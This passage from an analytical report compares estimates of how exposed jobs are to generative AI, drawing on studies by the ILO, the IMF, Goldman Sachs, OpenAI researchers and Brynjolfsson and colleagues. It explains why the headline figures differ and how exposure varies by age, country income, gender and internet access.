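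The 21 percent fall in postings that Demirci and colleagues found was also in online freelance work. They found a similar fall in postings for image creation after image generators came out. Each fall followed the release of a tool for that kind of work, which makes it more likely that AI was the cause.

These results mainly concern jobs with automation potential, or Gradient 4 in the newer index. A freelance client often buys a single task, such as a translation or a logo, so the job includes few other tasks that would still need a person. A staff translator who also advises clients might fare better.

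### Young workers and hiring

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied whole jobs, using monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million workers from the US payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's beta scores from the OpenAI study. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after controls for changes at their firms. The 13 percent mentioned earlier comes from the paper's first version, which used data to July. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable decline.

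"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" separates automation from augmentation using Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models. Conversations in which people hand over a task count as automation, and those in which they learn, check their work or refine it with Claude count as augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate work, but not in those where they mostly use it to augment their work.

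The August 2026 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025 by the same measure. Nearly all of the shortfall came from reduced hiring, with no sign that employers were dismissing more young people.

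There are good reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to 9 points. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects jobs. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

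The study supports the general distinction between automation and augmentation, but it separates the two by how people use AI, so it does not directly test the ILO's formulas, Goldman Sachs's cut-off or the IMF's complementarity. It also suggests a weakness in all three methods, which each give a whole occupation one label. AI may help an experienced accountant and still make it harder for a graduate to get a first job in accounting.

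### Overall employment

None of this has produced a visible loss of jobs across the US economy. In the ADP data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent overall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. The 2025 version of the payroll study cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of minimal effects on the earnings and hours of Danish entry-level workers.

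*Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review from the Brookings Institution, concludes that the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgment about causes, but the gap for young workers in the ADP data is real and has widened, whatever its cause.

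## Why the headline numbers differ

Different ways of measuring exposure can give different, correct figures for the same workforce. If a country has five occupations with equal numbers of workers, and AI could do 5, 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent of the tasks in them, then 80 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could do at least 10 percent of the tasks, but only 20 percent are in occupations where it could do at least half. Averaging the five percentages gives 31 percent of work exposed. A rule like the one the IMF's staff used, which counts occupations above the median, includes the top two occupations and so 40 percent of workers.

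The four rules also respond differently when AI improves. If AI can do another five percent of the tasks in every occupation, the average rises from 31 to 36 percent. The share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed doubles from 20 to 40 percent, because the occupation at 45 percent reaches the 50 percent threshold. The count above the median stays at 40 percent.

### The US estimates in the same units

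The OpenAI study's 80 percent and Goldman Sachs's one quarter look like a serious disagreement, but one is a share of workers and the other a share of work. Both teams published enough detail for a comparison in the same units:

| Measure | Invented workforce | OpenAI study | Goldman Sachs, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed | 80 percent | 80 percent | 70 percent |
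| Workers with at least half of tasks exposed | 20 percent | 19 percent | 7 percent |
| Average share of tasks exposed | 31 percent | 30 percent | 25 percent |

The 30 percent comes from the human ratings for the average occupation, with tasks that need added software counted at half weight. It weights all occupations equally, whereas Goldman Sachs weighted them by employment, so the match is approximate. Even so, most of the apparent disagreement disappears. The largest remaining difference is in the middle row, because most of the occupations that Hatzius and colleagues count as exposed fall below that threshold.

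The OpenAI study's own figures vary more than this. The share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is 3 percent if tasks that need added software are excluded, 19 percent if they count at half weight, and 49 percent if they count at full weight. Half weight has a large effect at this threshold because an occupation in which every task needs added software would score exactly 50 percent.

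The share of tasks changes in the same way. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of all US workers' tasks, and that added software raises this to between 47 and 56 percent. The low figures were already of limited use in 2023, because people could already buy such software. The researchers give as examples GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Casetext's tools for legal research.

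Specialists also mix up units. Goldman Sachs's report charts its 25 percent estimate beside five earlier ones, ranging from 23 to 47 percent, and labels them all as shares of full-time equivalent employment. But the 47 percent, from Frey and Osborne, is the share of US workers in occupations above a threshold for high automation risk. The bank's economists call their own estimate relatively conservative and attribute this mainly to their narrower focus on generative AI, though the different units probably explain some of the gap.

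### How Goldman Sachs reached 300 million

Goldman Sachs found 25 percent of work exposed in the United States and 24 percent in the euro area, the two economies it studied in detail. To extend these results to the world, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies, because farms there are run so differently. They estimated that 18 percent of the world's work is exposed.

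Adjusting for how many people work in each occupation can lower a total considerably without any change in what AI can do. In the invented workforce, suppose 60 percent of workers are in the occupation with 5 percent of its tasks exposed and 10 percent are in each of the other four. The average share of tasks exposed then falls from 31 to 18 percent.

The bank also assumed that farm jobs in emerging economies have zero exposure, although it put exposure at 28 percent for farming, fishing and forestry jobs in the US and at 21 percent for skilled farm workers in the euro area. This lowers the global total by two to three percentage points for every tenth of the world's workforce employed on farms in emerging economies. The assumption is reasonable, since much of the exposed work on an American farm is presumably planning and record-keeping that a smallholder hardly does. But the same reasoning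 applies to shops, offices and workshops in poorer countries, and there the bank adjusted only for the industry mix.

The 18 percent is hard to reconcile with the better-known 300 million full-time equivalents. If 300 million is 18 percent of the total, there are about 1.7 billion jobs. But the ILO's figures imply that roughly 3.4 billion people were in work, and 18 percent of that is more than 600 million. The report's text doesn't give the number of jobs behind the calculation or explain the gap.

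Part-time work can't explain the gap, because the average worker would have to work only half of full-time hours. Leaving out farm workers in emerging economies wouldn't be enough either, since they are far fewer than half of all workers. More likely, the 300 million covers only some countries. The report's estimate of global productivity growth applies to "countries in our coverage". Until the bank publishes its base, the 18 percent is the safer figure to quote.

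### How the ILO builds a world total

The ILO's researchers started from labour force surveys, in which statistical offices ask households about their work. For the 2023 scores, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had survey data at the level of ISCO-08's 436 occupations for only 59 countries, eight of them high-income and eight low-income. Many more countries publish figures for broader groups of occupations, so the researchers filled the gaps in steps:

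1. In the 59 countries, they calculated what share of the jobs in each broader group had automation or augmentation potential.
2. They averaged these shares within each of four country income groups.
3. They applied the averages to countries that report only the broader groups.
4. They repeated this with ever broader groups until they had 141 countries, estimated the remaining 48 in the same way, and matched the results to the ILO's employment totals for 2021.

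The method assumes that a broad group such as clerical workers contains much the same mix of detailed occupations in every country at a given income level. Because the estimate draws on few detailed surveys from rich countries, the 5.5 percent figure for high-income countries is less exact than it looks. The researchers advise reading the world figures as a general trend.

A later ILO paper shows how much this step can matter. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the 2025 index to 135 countries, which have about two thirds of the world's workers but don't include China. For countries without detailed data, they used exposure averages from a country similar in occupations, income, internet use, region and population. They estimate average exposure at about 32 percent of employment in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones, compared with 34 and 11 percent in the ILO's own totals from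 the same index. Their low-income figure is more than a third higher, even though the scores for each occupation hadn't changed. The differences must come from the countries covered, the surveys used, and how the researchers filled gaps and averaged the results.

### From the 2023 scores to the 2025 index

A fair comparison of the ILO's two world totals has to include every exposed group from the 2023 estimate. In the version of their study published in a journal in 2025, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond report automation potential for 3.7 percent of women's jobs and 1.4 percent of men's, which implies about 2.3 percent overall. Augmentation potential adds about 13 percent and the "big unknown" 16.2 percent, for a total of a little over 31 percent. By this count, total exposure fell to 25 percent in the new index, while the most exposed group grew from 2.3 to 3.3 percent.

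The six-point fall in the ILO's total between 2023 and 2025 must come almost entirely from the change of method, because AI didn't become less capable and the world's mix of occupations doesn't change that fast. The new index uses different tasks and raters, and it has a "minimal exposure" category that the ILO leaves out of the 25 percent. Under the 2023 rule, a job with an average score of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.13 had augmentation potential. A job with low average exposure and moderate variation now falls under minimal exposure, so some jobs of this kind may have dropped out of the total.

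The comparison also depends heavily on the "big unknown", which makes up about half of the 31 percent. If that group had been two fifths smaller, the total wouldn't have fallen.

The rise from 2.3 to 3.3 percent is harder to interpret. The ILO plausibly attributes higher exposure in some media, software and finance jobs to the growing abilities of generative AI. However, "automation potential" and Gradient 4 have different boundaries, and a change of method that moved the total by six points could easily move the top group by one. Until someone applies the same rule to both sets of scores, the increase is weak evidence of a real change.

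### Country income

All the international estimates show more exposure in richer countries. The table compares the 2025 ILO index with the IMF staff's figures. The IMF staff use one group for emerging market economies, while the ILO uses two middle-income groups.

| Countries | ILO, 2025: any gradient | IMF staff, 2024: above the median |
|---|---|---|
| High-income (IMF: advanced economies) | 34 percent | 60 percent |
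| Upper-middle-income (IMF: emerging market economies) | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Lower-middle-income (IMF: emerging market economies) | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Low-income | 11 percent | 26 percent |

The IMF's figures are higher at every level, largely because of its median rule. Both columns show the same pattern because both depend on how many people work in offices, in shops and on farms.

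Rich and poor countries differ most in their share of jobs that AI might automate. In the 2023 scores, 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries had automation potential, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income ones. The shares with augmentation potential were much closer, at 13.4 and 10.4 percent. The automation gap is wide mainly because much of the automation group is clerical work, which employs few people in poor countries.

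People with similar education have similar exposure wherever they live. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 37.7 percent of college graduates in high-income countries and 32.5 percent in low-income ones have exposed jobs. Countries with low national totals therefore still have high exposure among a small group who tend to have some of the better jobs. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households are exposed, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth.

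The ILO's researchers see a longer-term risk that counts of existing jobs can't measure. As countries grow richer, more of their people usually move into office work, which has been an important route into paid employment for women. If AI does much of that work, poorer countries may never create those jobs. This concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about future development that the exposure scores can't confirm.

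### Women and men

Women are more exposed than men in both ILO indices. In the 2023 index, 7.8 percent of women's jobs and 2.9 percent of men's in high-income countries had automation potential. In the 2025 index, the jobs at highest risk made up 9.6 percent of women's employment and 3.5 percent of men's. The ratio is about 2.7 in both, even though almost all of the scoring changed, so the gap between women and men is one of the more dependable results.

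The ratio of women to men at risk depends on the threshold. When Gmyrek and colleagues count Gradient 3 as well as Gradient 4, 17 percent of women and about 11 percent of men in high-income countries are in jobs at risk of automation, a ratio of only 1.5. The wider group probably includes more of the software and finance jobs that many men hold.

Gmyrek and colleagues found that the gap between women and men remains after accounting for age, education, economic sector and whether people live in a town. In their statistical model, a woman's odds of having a job at risk of automation, rather than one with little or no exposure, are about 2.4 times a man's. For jobs that AI might augment, her odds are only about 1.2 times his.

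### Internet access

The totals for poorer countries assume that workers there could use AI if it suited their tasks, but many aren't online. Gmyrek and colleagues examined workers' internet access in 49 countries with 43 percent of the world's workers. They used survey answers where they had them and a statistical model for the rest. The model matched known answers about 83 percent of the time.

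In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so just 1.2 percent of workers have an exposed job in which they could use AI. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online. Shop assistants make up 5.1 percent of employment in Guinea-Bissau and 6.7 percent in Poland, so the two countries look alike in an exposure index. But nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

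The shortfall is smaller across the whole sample. Of 442 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2, where AI is more likely to help than replace the worker, 67 million (15 percent) lack a connection. The researchers think the true gap is larger, because good data are missing for many of the poorest countries. But their surveys for Mali and Guinea-Bissau date from 2021, and access may well have spread since then. Those surveys also record internet access at home, not at work. Being online doesn't mean someone uses AI, so these figures show at most where people could use it.

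Gmyrek and colleagues also conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption before the benefits, a point the ILO put at the front of its press release. Workers whose jobs AI could automate are mostly online already, even in poor countries. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13 percent have such jobs, and 72 percent of that group have internet access. Workers whom AI could help are much less likely to have internet access.

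The difference in access is convincing, but it doesn't establish that displacement will come first. An internet connection makes rapid automation possible in these offices, but an employer also has to save money by replacing a clerk, and clerks in poor countries earn little. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond made this point about the earlier estimate, noting that low wages make new technology relatively expensive to adopt.

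### The same job title in different countries

Gmyrek and colleagues combined two international skills surveys, the OECD's PIAAC for 31 mostly richer countries and the World Bank's STEP for 15 poorer ones, and found that workers with the same job title do less analytical work in poorer countries. They estimated how an occupation's exposure score relates to computer use, routine manual tasks, analytical tasks and dealing with people. They then used this relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country from what workers there do.

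The new scores rise much more steeply with national income than the original ones. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up.

The downward correction for poorer countries is probably right in direction, but its size is uncertain. The two surveys use different questions about tasks, and many people in the STEP countries didn't answer; non-response averaged 38 percent for questions on reading at work. The researchers therefore estimated all the task measures for STEP workers from their answers to questions about computer use, which were worded the same in both surveys. Earlier work by Caunedo and colleagues found that such estimates correlate strongly with the raw answers. Even so, a low score for analytical work in Ghana or Laos largely reflects how little people there used computers when they were interviewed for STEP, between 2012 and 2016,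 and offices in those countries may have changed a good deal since.

The adjustment also doesn't produce a corrected headline figure to replace the 11 percent for low-income countries. The ILO's gradients depend on how scores vary between the tasks in a job, but the new method gives only one score per group of occupations, so Gmyrek and colleagues chose not to reassign jobs to gradients.

Local conditions may be a poor guide for work that crosses borders. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace where clients, mostly in rich countries, hire freelancers, many of them in developing countries. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39 percent and the value of contracts by 48 percent. These freelancers are all online, and they can lose orders when a client abroad starts using AI, even if few people around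 them use it.
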